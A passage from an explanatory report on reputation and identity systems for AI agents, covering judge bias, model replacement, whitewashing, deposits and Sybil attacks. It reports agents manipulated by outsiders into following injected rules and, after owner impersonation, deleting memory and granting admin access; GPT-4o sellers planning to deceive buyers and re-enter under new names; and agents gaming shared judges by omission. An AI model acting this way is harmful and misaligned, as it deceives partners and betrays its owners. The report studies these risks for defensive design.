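Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four open-weight families gave their own family's responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave those responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) found such a bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The bias does not always decide the ranking, however. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, by Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 scored how fairly service agents handled complaints and rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above itself.

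Most of these experiments tested answers to questions or the quality of responses, so their error rates cannot be applied to reputations. But they suggest how a shared judge could harm an agent it misjudges. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good agent that a shared judge wrongly rates as bad would be shut out in the same way.

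In the theoretical models, a misjudged agent soon recovers because errors are random and its next good action will probably be judged correctly. A language model's errors can depend on a name or a turn of phrase, so it may misjudge the same agent again. Agents could also exploit these errors. If vague descriptions make refusals look more acceptable, an agent that writes its own account of each encounter could leave out what the recipient needed, and the same omission would work on every partner that uses the same judge.

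## What stays the same in an AI agent over time

In the models of cooperation, a reputation belongs to a player that lasts from one round to the next, is recognisable to others, remembers its partners, and later faces the consequences of what it does now. AI agents meet these four conditions only partly, because someone can change almost any component of an agent without changing its name.

### What can change under one name

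In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six agents over two weeks in February 2026. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with storage, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Their instructions, personalities and memories were text files that the agents could edit and that OpenClaw gave to the model at every turn.

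| Component | Who can change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The operator, or the provider through an update | The agent treats every partner differently |
| Instructions | The operator, the agent, or an outsider who persuades it | A helpful agent starts refusing |
| Memory | The same three | The agent forgets who cheated it |
| Tools | The operator or the framework's developers | The agent gains abilities or loses them |
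| Owner | A buyer or an intruder | The agent pursues other goals |
| Key | The operator when renewing it, or a thief | Someone else acts under the agent's name |

In one test, a researcher who did not own an agent persuaded it to write a set of rules with him and save a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, so he could later change the agent's behaviour without touching its files. At first the agent followed his harmful additions only about half the time, but it eventually complied each time after he reworded them.

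An agent can also get a new name and keep everything else. If an operator copies the model, instructions, memory and tools to another account, the new agent will probably behave like the old one but will have no record. The operator may do this to move to another platform or to escape a bad reputation.

### Testing the four assumptions

How long an agent lasts depends on what counts as the agent. A running copy may exist for a single task, while the deployment it belongs to may continue for months through several changes of model. Suppose partners discard what they know about an agent whenever its model changes, which happens once every 100 rounds on average. With δ = 0.99, their knowledge survives each round with a probability of only about 0.98. If only the victim retaliates, cooperation then holds among up to 99 agents instead of 199. Cooperation based on a public record is affected much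 less, since it requires a probability of only 1/3. But a replacement date that everyone knows is more harmful than a random one, because an agent loses nothing by defecting just before its record ends.

During the live study, *recognition* worked in one channel and failed in another. An outsider changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that his user ID was different and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as its owner. It followed his instructions to delete its memory files, change its name and give him administrative access.

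Other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed, so the test shows that impersonation can work but not how often it does. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on one chat service but not when the agent meets the owner elsewhere.

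The failure also involved *memory*, because the agent had identified the impostor once and could not use that knowledge in the new channel. Direct reciprocity can tolerate a lot of random forgetting. If a tit-for-tat agent forgets its partner's last action with probability f and then helps as if they had never met, it still holds its ground against constant refusal when

w(1 − f) > c/b = 1/3.

The agent needs to remember only about a third of refusals at w = 0.99, but 83% at w = 0.4. However, a cheat that can choose where to reappear makes f close to 1 for itself, no matter how good the agent's memory is on average.

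Agents can also lose track of their own actions. One in the live study kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it how to track its replies. Its operators eventually restricted it to unread messages. OpenClaw provides daily logs, a long-term memory file and a search tool, but two weeks is too short to show how well these work over months or years.

An AI agent hardly bears the later consequences of its actions. If partners stop helping it, its operator or principal loses the benefit. While the model's weights stay fixed, a bad outcome can change the agent's behaviour only through the text it reads, and an operator can change the prompt at any time.

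The operator's patience may therefore be what matters in the models. A company that expects to stay in business for years has reason to protect its reputation, even if each running copy of its agent lasts for minutes. That incentive affects which model and instructions the company chooses and how willing it is to correct an agent that misbehaves.

### A model replaced overnight

Suppose a supplier's agent has helped with 198 of 200 requests from partners in good standing. Its operator then replaces the model but keeps the name, key, instructions, memory and tools. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, agents helped between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model, which gives a rough idea of how much the replacement could change the agent's behavior.

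After an operator replaces an agent's model, the agent's record is still evidence about what the operator kept, such as the agent's access to data and the care that went into its instructions. The record predicts the agent's willingness to help only to the extent that this willingness depends on those things. For example, a partner might think there is an even chance that the new model behaves like the old one, which almost always helped, and expect help 60% of the time if it doesn't. The partner should then expect help about 80% of the time.

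If the new model helps only 60% of the time, a lifetime average will fall slowly. It is still 97% after ten more requests, four of them refused, and 91% after 50 more requests. A record of the last 20 encounters would show about 60% after 20 requests, but would discard most of the evidence about an agent that had not changed. If the record marked the date of the replacement, partners could see the earlier history and decide how much weight to give it.

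The partners lose first. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four that the agent refuses lose 12 in total, while the operator saves 4. If a public record follows simple standing or stern judging, the operator later loses about 3 in help from others for each unjustified refusal, or 12 in total. The operator then has good reason to restore the old model, but the four partners do not recover their losses. If the provider changed the model without telling the operator, the operator loses standing for a decision it did not make.

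### What a record can attach to

A registry's designers have to choose whose conduct it records. This choice affects how much evidence the registry collects and who has a reason to behave well.

| The record follows | What it predicts | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | That copy's conduct while it lasts | Almost none near the end of its task |
| A deployment under one name | Conduct until someone changes a component | The operator protects the name while it is worth keeping |
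| A model | Tendencies shared by all agents that use it | The provider improves the model, while each operator can free-ride |
| An operator | How well it chooses and supervises its agents | The operator bears the loss from all its agents |
| A principal | What kind of instructions and supervision to expect | The principal bears the loss even after changing operators |

The choice matters more when an agent has copies. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies with the same model and instructions, and each has had five encounters with good recipients. If the configuration refuses a tenth of good recipients, any single copy has a 59% chance of having refused none. Together, the copies have about 50 refusals in 500 encounters, which leaves little doubt that the configuration sometimes refuses good recipients. Evidence about one copy is evidence about all of them, at least until their memories make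 them behave differently.

Treating copies as one partner also makes direct reciprocity workable in a larger network. In a network of 10,000 agents, where 100 operators each run 100 copies, an agent that has been cheated meets the same cheat again about once in 10,000 rounds, but it meets some copy run by the same operator about once in 100. If it refuses to cooperate with any of those copies, the operator's expected loss from cheating once rises from about 0.02 to about 2, which is more than the 1 it saved by cheating.

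The calculation changes if copies of one model belong to different operators. Suppose they share one record, and each refusal reduces the help the group later receives by 3. If that loss is split equally among 1,000 operators, the one whose agent refused loses 0.003 and saves 1 by refusing. The shared record deters refusal only if fewer than three operators share it. Partners can still use a record for the whole model to learn something about an agent they have never met, and the record gives the provider a reason to improve the model, but it gives an individual operator little reason to avoid refusals.

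Even a record for a single operator can conceal a bad agent. If a registry lists an operator as good when its agents help at least 95% of the time, an operator with 1,000 equally busy agents can let 50 of them refuse everyone and still be listed as good, provided the rest always help. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*. An agent may be reliable in one line of business but not in another, and a single score lets it use the reputation it earned in the first to win trust in the second. They propose separate reputations for different topics.

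### Proof of identity and evidence of conduct

Most existing schemes establish who is calling. The simplest use an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it. API keys are still common. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 46% of more than 1,600 technical leaders said they authenticated agents with shared API keys. It also cites tests by the security company DataDome in which about 80% of sites let through agents with a false identity. Both companies sell products in this field, so the figures need independent confirmation.

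Certificates offer stronger proof. An agent signs a message with a private key, which it never sends, and the certificate links the matching public key to a name. SPIFFE, a standard already used for cloud software, issues credentials of this kind to running programs. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE certifies which machine or software container is running, but not which model is inside or how that model behaves.

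The Agent Name Service, an open specification, ties an agent's name to an internet domain. The project's page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, gives an example in which a partner can check that the name belongs to the domain, the registration is current and the caller holds the right key. A transparency log keeps a record that others can inspect. The example name also contains a version number. If an operator gives each new version its own name, a reputation attached to the full name starts again with every release, while one attached to the domain continues.

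A delegated credential proves what an agent may do on someone's behalf. Biometric Update describes a design by the identity company Indicio in which a traveller tells an agent to book an aisle seat for no more than $1,500. The traveller's device signs a mandate tied to the amount, the seller and the transaction, so nobody can reuse it for another purchase. Indicio has demonstrated an agent that checks a person's credential, but having agents authenticate each other is still a goal.

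None of these checks establishes whether the agent will keep its word. An agent with a valid certificate and mandate can still send a bad file, and an anonymous one may send a good one. A reputation system can use the certificate to find the agent's record.

Ramil and colleagues want to link an agent's identity more closely to the model behind it. They point out that an operator could register a valid identity, build a good reputation and then secretly substitute a harmful model. Their proposal has four layers: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour over time, a cryptographic identity, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a responsible person. If the agent's behaviour no longer matches its declared model, the system flags a possible substitution. The proposal leaves out secure hardware that could certify the running program, so it relies heavily on the behavioural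 check to detect substitutions.

Such a check detects large changes sooner than small ones. If an agent's chance of helping falls from 99% to 60%, it has only an 8% chance of helping five times in a row. If it falls to 97%, the agent still has a 22% chance of helping 50 times in a row. A harmful model could also behave normally until a valuable transaction arrives. An honest upgrade changes the model's fingerprint just as a dishonest one does, so partners can use the fingerprint to detect a change but have to judge for themselves whether it matters.

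Older reputation systems did not have to deal with this. EigenTrust, for example, combines users' ratings of one another in file-sharing networks into a global score. Zhang and colleagues note that it assumes fairly stable identities and does not address replaced code. They propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. Their evidence so far comes from a prototype that measures the overhead of verification and from simulations of the reputation system.

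### Standards work in late 2026

NIST has not yet settled what an agent's identity should consist of. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with research on agent security and identity as one of three priorities. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It asked the public several questions, including whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should change with its task, and whether an identity should belong to particular hardware, software or an organisation.

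Companies and standards bodies agreed on some basics in separate filings to NIST. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those that wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that can be revoked quickly. The filings treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as a foundation that was incomplete for agents.

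In its August post, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It considers SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access, usable now within companies. Identifying consumer agents is harder because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance's work on linking agents to their users is still at an early stage.

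NIST followed this with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have a distinct identity that others can trace to whoever launched it, and a log of its actions that it cannot alter. If future partners can see this log, it would prevent the selective erasure that destroys cooperation in Pei's model. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not satisfy every principle.

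NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term) leaves open whether the project will produce a working demonstration or something else. The project was still collecting comments in November. The original proposal concerned agents in enterprise settings, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). A company can issue credentials to its own agents, but it still has to decide how to treat agents from outside.

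The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on the same questions. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, IETF 127. In a joint session, the groups responsible for OAuth and for WIMSE, an emerging standard for identifying software across several systems, discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. Existing OAuth identifiers have not always distinguished the two clearly. Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing delegated actions.

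The distinction matters for reputation when, for example, an agent creates a subagent for part of a task. The subagent may run the same software as thousands of others and disappear within minutes. A partner may need to know only that the subagent has permission to act. But to hold anyone responsible for a bad result, the partner must also be able to trace the subagent to whoever created it.

### Persistent agents or accountable principals

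Some developers want to give agents the continuity that reputation models assume. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes most current agents as interchangeable copies of a base model that carry neither reputation nor self-knowledge from one session to the next. The system it presents keeps typed memories, notes, skills, plans and relationships with other agents. Nie, Guo and colleagues argue that a lasting identity lets others rely on an agent's past performance instead of its own claims. They also cite research in which users treated a consistent identity as part of an unwritten agreement with their agent, so operators may have commercial reasons to preserve that identity.

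Such agents are beginning to appear in a limited form. Shapira and colleagues' agents had storage that lasted between conversations and could start tasks on a schedule. But they rarely used scheduling and usually waited for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Nie and colleagues also make their case as builders of a persistent agent, and storing more memories does not make those memories accurate.

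Continuity can also make reviews a poor guide to how agents behave. Nie and colleagues want agents to keep learning after deployment and, where appropriate, to pass what they have learned to new ones. After a year of learning, an agent may behave quite differently than it did when it earned its early reviews, even though nobody has replaced any part of it. A new agent that receives its skills may perform just as well but have no reviews.

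The alternative is to hold principals accountable and treat an agent's record mainly as evidence of how they choose and supervise their agents. A principal stays the same when the model changes, and can pay compensation or switch to a different agent. NIST's emphasis on tracing agents to whoever launched them fits this approach. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, for example when it exceeds a travel budget or buys something its user told it not to.

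Owners do not control everything their agents do. In the live study, outsiders persuaded agents to act against their owners, and the model's provider had shaped the agents' behaviour before the owners wrote any instructions. Making an owner pay encourages the owner to improve security, but it gives the provider little reason to improve the model unless the owner can recover some of the loss from the provider or switch to another one. A record of the model's conduct across many owners would help to show whether the owner or the provider was at fault.

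Linking agents to people also reduces privacy. Flanagan describes an agent that has to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets its user to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single seller needs all this information, but services that recognise the same principal could combine what they know. An agent can prove that it is authorised to act without revealing who authorised it. A registry could therefore record conduct under a code and leave the principal's name with a trusted party that discloses it only in a dispute. But if every service used the same code, they could still link the principal's activities without knowing the name.

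## Leaving a bad reputation behind by taking a new identity

A record kept under a code protects a principal's privacy, but it also lets the principal abandon that record. An agent with a bad reputation can drop its name and return under a new one, which economists call whitewashing. The agent then bears the expense of getting the new name and the loss from being treated as a newcomer instead of a member in good standing. If both are zero, a bad reputation deters nobody, because an agent could change its name after every round and go on cheating, like the cheat that keeps moving to partners who know nothing about its past.

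### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation agents can sustain when they can change names freely. In their model, agents meet in random pairs and simultaneously decide whether to help each other. After each round, a share α of the agents leaves and newcomers replace them. Agents can see the full history of every name but can't tell a newcomer from an existing member who has taken a new name.

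If names were permanent, agents could help everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous round. This fails when agents can change names freely, because an offender comes back as a newcomer and everyone helps it. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a strategy they call "paying your dues". A newcomer that meets a veteran in good standing gives help and receives none. Two newcomers help each other, as do two veterans. After one round, the newcomer becomes a veteran. An agent that breaks these rules gets no more help under its old name, so it does best to take a new one and pay dues again.

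In the running example, an agent that refuses to help saves 1 now. It then returns under a new name and spends a round giving help without receiving any. The help it misses would have been worth 3 in that round, or δb = 2.97 today, so one such round is more than enough to deter refusal. Veterans could demand these dues in only about 34% of rounds, chosen by a public random signal, and an agent that refused would still be no better off.

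Online traders have invented similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped at once to established buyers. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, the trader with no reputation sent their card first.

Veterans demand these dues from honest newcomers too. When a veteran refuses a newcomer, the newcomer loses 3 and the veteran saves 1, so together they lose 2. Newcomers recover part of their loss later, when they collect dues as veterans. Repeating Friedman and Resnick's calculation with b = 3 and c = 1, and with dues demanded only as often as necessary, gives an average net loss of about 0.7 per agent over its lifetime. This is small compared with the roughly 200 that an agent earns if it stays for 100 rounds.

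The loss is larger when many agents are new. If agents stay for five rounds on average, a fifth of the population is new in any round, and dues use up about 8% of the gains from cooperation, or 16% if veterans demand dues in every round. If agents stay for less than two rounds on average, a single round of dues no longer deters cheating, because a cheat is too likely to leave before facing it. Dues therefore work badly when each name belongs to a single short-lived copy of an AI agent.

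Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where agents sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which veterans refuse to cooperate with newcomers. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new identity. Having only the veteran refuse creates this gap with the smallest total loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. In the hazing period of Russell and colleagues' model, both partners refuse and each loses 2, so the pair loses 4 instead of the 2 it would lose if only the veteran refused.

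Agents could try to spare honest newcomers by demanding dues only after a round in which someone cheats. This works in a small population. With 100 agents and one mistake per 1,000 decisions, about 90% of rounds contain no mistakes, so most newcomers would owe no dues. With 10,000 agents, almost every round contains a mistake, so newcomers would almost always owe dues.

People also distrust newcomers when identities are easy to replace. Wibral (2025), in *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, compared two laboratory markets, one of which let sellers erase their ratings and start again. In that market, sellers were less trustworthy and buyers trusted them less, especially if they were new. But buyers still profited on average from trusting sellers, and Wibral found evidence that sellers behaved better than they would have with no reputation system. Reputation still helps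 when agents can shed it, though less, which fits Friedman and Resnick's result.

### Charging for names, or issuing only one

An entry fee can replace dues. In the running example, a fee of 1.02 is enough because it is worth slightly more than 1 even when the agent pays it a round later. A fee also wastes less than dues because it transfers money instead of preventing useful help.

A single fee has to suit everyone, which is difficult when members differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which members stay for ten rounds on average and wealthy members mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cooperation earns 1 per round, and refusing a partner who helps earns an extra 1. To deter wealthy members from cheating, the fee must be at least 111. A poor agent expects to earn only about 10 from its entire membership, so it won't join. A lower fee would admit poor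 members, but wealthy ones would then profit from cheating and buying new names.

Returning the money to members would make the fee less of a burden, but Friedman and Resnick point out that some members would then stay just to collect it, while those who leave early would not recover their fee. A slow registration process also discourages new names, but it wastes everyone's time.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary issues each person at most one special name for each arena, such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. People can still join under an ordinary name, but nobody cooperates with them. Because people can't get a second special name to escape a bad record, members can immediately trust newcomers who use one, and people fail to cooperate only by mistake.

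The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. An applicant proves who she is and submits her new name in the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks that she has not already received one and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the name inside. She then opens the envelope and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. She can wait a while before using it to keep the intermediary from guessing that it is hers by when it first appears.

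Using a different name in each arena also makes it harder for services to link a principal's activities. A wider arena makes people more accountable, because a bad record affects them in more places, but it also reveals more about them. The scheme depends on reliable proof of who is applying for a name, and someone who borrows other people's identities can still collect several. The scheme would probably be harder to enforce for companies than for individuals, since an owner can set up another company.

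### When a good reputation becomes tempting

All these measures make it less attractive to start over under a new identity. But a good reputation may also let an agent handle more money, which gives it more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this conflict in *Tempting the Agent*. They have in mind AI agents that trade on blockchains, where a new identity can cost very little.

In their model, an agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine v(F, M), the amount of business clients give the agent each round. Business increases with both F and M, and is zero if the ratings are as bad as possible (F = 0) or have no recent evidence behind them (M = 0).

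In each round the agent either works honestly or takes some of what clients have entrusted to it. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. If it takes the money, it loses reputation and any deposit it made, and it may also have to pay to re-enter the market.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Business entrusted to the agent in this round | 100 |
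| θ | Share of that business the agent can take | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the business | 0.05 |
| κS | Deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats, as a share of the business | 0 or 0.4 |
| a | Cost per round of tying up each unit of the deposit | 0.02 |
| κR | Fixed cost of re-entering the market | 10 |

Looking only at the current round, taking the money earns more than honest work if

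[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]·v − κR > 0.

With no deposit, the agent can take 50 and pay 10 to return, which leaves 40. Honest work earns a fee of 5, so cheating earns 35 more. With a deposit of 40, the agent takes 50 but loses the deposit and pays the re-entry cost, which leaves nothing. Honest work earns 5 minus 0.8 for tying up the deposit, or 4.2. The left-hand side is therefore −4.2, so the agent earns more by working honestly.

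The test also shows how a better reputation can put clients at risk. Without a deposit, an agent with 20 units of business would lose 1 by cheating, because the re-entry cost exceeds the extra money it could take. Cheating becomes profitable once its business grows beyond about 22 units. The agent could therefore build its reputation honestly and steal only after clients had trusted it with more than that amount.

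### Counting the future

Gatta and colleagues call this test myopic because it ignores the agent's future earnings. In the full model, the agent compares cheating with honest work. Cheating yields what the agent can take now plus the discounted value of starting over. Honest work yields its present earnings plus the discounted value of the reputation it keeps. A good reputation brings more business, which increases both what the agent can steal and what it would give up by cheating.

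Which effect grows faster depends on how patient the agent is. When each round changes reputation only slightly, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if

(θ − κS)(1 − δ) − f + aκS > 0,

where δ again measures how much the future counts (Gatta and colleagues write β). If the expression is negative, temptation falls as reputation improves. Without a deposit, the condition becomes θ > f/(1 − δ), meaning that the agent can take more from each unit of business than it would earn in fees from that unit forever.

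With θ = 0.5 and f = 0.05, this happens only if δ is below 0.9. At δ = 0.99, an agent with 100 units of business can expect future fees worth about 500, so it has little reason to destroy its reputation for 50. The one-period test and the full model give opposite results for the same agent.

But the long-run calculation assumes that a new name stays unattractive to clients for a long time. If clients quickly trust new names, even a patient agent will cheat. Suppose the agent has no business for several rounds after cheating and then recovers all of it at once. At δ = 0.99, cheating pays if the agent has seven empty rounds or fewer, because it gains 40 now and gives up less than 39 in fees.

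Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 reputation levels and 300 maturity levels, and measured the share of combinations where cheating was best. In their baseline, an agent could take 70% of its business, earned a 6% fee and paid a re-entry cost equal to 5% of the maximum business. Larger deposits and greater patience generally reduced the share of combinations where cheating was best.

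According to the formula for very slow changes in reputation, with δ = 0.9, a = 0.03 and no deposit, an agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum, and then cheats. A deposit of about 8% of its business removes the incentive to cheat at every level. The one-period test would require a deposit of 61%, because it ignores the future income that already discourages cheating. The numerical solution matched the formula closely when reputation changed slowly, but when it changed faster, the temptation to cheat could rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

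### Keeping the old name

Gatta and colleagues found that agents that have to keep their names generally behave worse than agents that start again under new ones. For an established agent, cheating is more attractive if it can continue under its old name, because much of its reputation survives the cheating.

In one numerical model, if each new rating counts for 10% of the score, one theft lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9. The record stays mature, so the agent loses only about 5% of its business. Under a new name it would begin with 1% of the maximum, so an agent that could choose would keep the old name.

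Permanent names therefore work only if clients or the registry also give serious misconduct much more weight than a single bad rating gets in a long average. Friedman and Resnick's strategy does this by denying a name all further help after one violation.

### What deposits cost honest agents

Deposits tie up money that agents could use elsewhere. At δ = 0.99 and a = 0.02, holding one unit of deposit forever costs 2 in present value, while forfeiting it costs only 1. A larger deposit can therefore make cheating more attractive to an agent with a lot of business, because cheating ends the cost of holding the deposit. In the limit where reputation changes very slowly, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat, provided that honest work remains profitable after paying for the deposit.

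Larger deposits can also reduce the quality of honest work. When an agent has to make a deposit for each additional unit of business, it earns less from that unit and has less reason to spend money on better ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce both problems.

In the model, every theft leads to forfeiture. In the example with a deposit of 40, honest work would remain the better choice only if forfeiture followed at least about 90% of thefts. If it followed only half, the agent would expect 20 from cheating, compared with 4.2 from honest work.

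### Deposits in a market of language models

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold products. Sellers knew the quality of their products, but buyers learned it only after paying. A seller earned 4 from an honestly advertised high-quality product and 6 from a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers then rated the seller, and everyone could see the rating totals.

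Lei and colleagues asked sellers about their intentions before the sellers acted. With ratings alone, 63% of the responses about re-entry indicated a plan to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter. These are stated plans, and the questions may have suggested them, but some sellers did re-enter.

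In another version of the market, sellers who advertised high quality could back the listing with a deposit of 8. A deceived buyer could pay 1 to challenge the seller and receive the deposit, leaving the seller with a loss of 2. By these figures, honest high-quality sales earn more than false listings with a deposit if buyers challenge more than a quarter of those false listings.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
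|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Both sides earned more with deposits, but the size of the improvement depended on the setting. When sellers could message one another and Lei and colleagues put them under financial pressure, counterfeit sales fell to between 7 and 10 even with ratings alone. Deposits nearly eliminated counterfeit sales under two kinds of pressure, but only reduced them from 9.8 to 8.0 in a price war.

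Each condition had only five runs, and all runs used the same older model. The simulation also settled every challenge correctly. In a real market, someone would have to decide whether a product matched its description, and a seller could lose its deposit to a false complaint.

### Whom each remedy excludes

Each remedy keeps out or burdens different honest agents, and each needs someone to notice misconduct in a different way.

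| Remedy | Honest agents it excludes or burdens | What it assumes about detection |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Those with little money or few planned transactions | Partners notice misconduct and stop using the old name |
| Slow accumulation of trust | All newcomers, especially those that stay briefly | Partners notice misconduct before the agent can take more than its reputation is worth |
| Deposit | Those without spare capital | Someone proves misconduct before returning the deposit |
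| Identifying principals | Those who cannot or will not prove who they are | Someone traces misconduct to the right principal, possibly much later |

Fees and slow starts don't require anyone to link the new name to the old one or formally judge a dispute. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to forfeitable deposits because deposits need a central authority to decide when an agent has misbehaved. In Lei and colleagues' market, buyers report misbehavior, but the platform still has to check their claims.

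Fees and slow starts do not deter an agent that does not intend to return. Lei and colleagues cite research finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback shortly before leaving. A deposit still deters a departing agent if clients discover the misconduct before the deposit is returned. If an agent sells faulty software and the fault appears a year later, the deposit will probably have been returned. The client can then recover the loss only if someone can still identify the agent's principal and hold it liable.

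## False reports and the records that agent registries hold

Fees, deposits and slow starts depend on truthful reports of misconduct. The models of gossip mostly assumed honest reports, and in the ALIGN experiment the regular agents outnumbered the two that lied. An open registry can't guarantee an honest majority, because one party can file reports under as many names as it likes.

### One party, many names

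Security researchers call these names Sybil identities, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur asked how a network with no central authority could check that two names belong to different parties. The network could give every name a computing task at the same time, but a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as ten members. If the tests took place at different times, that party could pass as any number of members. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since invented members can vouch for one another. Douceur concluded that a large network needs an authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and simultaneous testing.

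Simple averages offer no protection. Suppose a supplier's agent usually fails to deliver, and each of its four real buyers gives it 20 points out of 100. Its owner then invents ten buyers who each give it 100. The average rises from 20 to

(4 × 20 + 10 × 100)/14 ≈ 77.

With 28 invented buyers, the average would reach 90. The median is even easier to inflate. Ten invented buyers raise it to 100 because they outnumber the real ones. The owner can also use invented buyers to lower a rival's score. If the rival's four real buyers all gave it 100, ten invented buyers who give it 0 lower its average to 29.

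### Weighting reports by the reporter's standing

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, counts a report in proportion to the reporter's own standing. Each agent i divides one unit of trust among the agents that have served it well, and c_ij is the share that goes to agent j. Agents that served it badly get nothing. The standing t of agent j is then

t_j = (1 − a) · Σ c_ij t_i + a · p_j,

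where the sum runs over all agents i. The last term reserves a fixed share a of all trust for a few agents that the network's founders chose in advance, and p_j is agent j's part of that share. Everyone's standing depends on everyone else's, so the system repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

In the example, the four real buyers pass no trust to the supplier. The ten invented buyers have none to pass on, because nobody outside their group trusts them. The supplier's standing is therefore zero, however many buyers its owner invents.

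This protection weakens once some honest agents trust the supplier. Let x be the trust they pass to it, and let a be 0.1. If the supplier passes its trust on to honest agents, its standing is about 0.9x. If it passes all its trust to one invented partner that passes it all back, its standing is 0.9x/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7x. The first invented partner therefore multiplies the supplier's standing by about five, and further ones add nothing.

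Cheng and Friedman asked in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) which ways of calculating reputation avoid this. They represented reports as a network of arrows, each with a number for how much one agent trusts another. A reputation function is *symmetric* if it uses only the pattern of arrows and gives no agent a special role. They proved that no symmetric function can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. An attacker can invent a complete copy of the network, including a double of the best-rated real agent, and a symmetric function has to give the double the same score as the original.

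A function that measures trust from a chosen starting point can better resist invented identities. Suppose a buyer trusts agent A at 5, and A trusts the supplier at 2. If a path's score is the lowest trust value along it, the supplier scores 2. Any identity the supplier invents can be reached only through A's trust in the supplier, so it can't score more than 2 either.

Cheng and Friedman give three conditions under which no agent can raise its score with Sybil identities. Making a path longer must never increase its value, strengthening an arrow must never reduce it, and splitting a path into several must never raise the total. An agent might still overtake others by lowering their scores. If the function adds up several paths, a rival that gets 2 of its 3.5 points through the supplier falls to 1.5 when the supplier withdraws its support. Counting only the best path prevents this, because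 an agent then never scores more than the agents on its best path.

The result assumes that the starting point is honest, that other agents' reports stay fixed, and that splitting into several identities doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents place in the attacker. It limits each identity's score but not the number of identities, so a supplier that scores 2 can create a hundred identities that each score 2 and cheat under one after another.

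Personal starting points can also bring back the disagreement that a public record was meant to remove, because two buyers who start from different agents may score the same supplier differently. A registry can choose one starting point for everyone, but then everyone has to trust whoever chooses it.

### What ERC-8004 records

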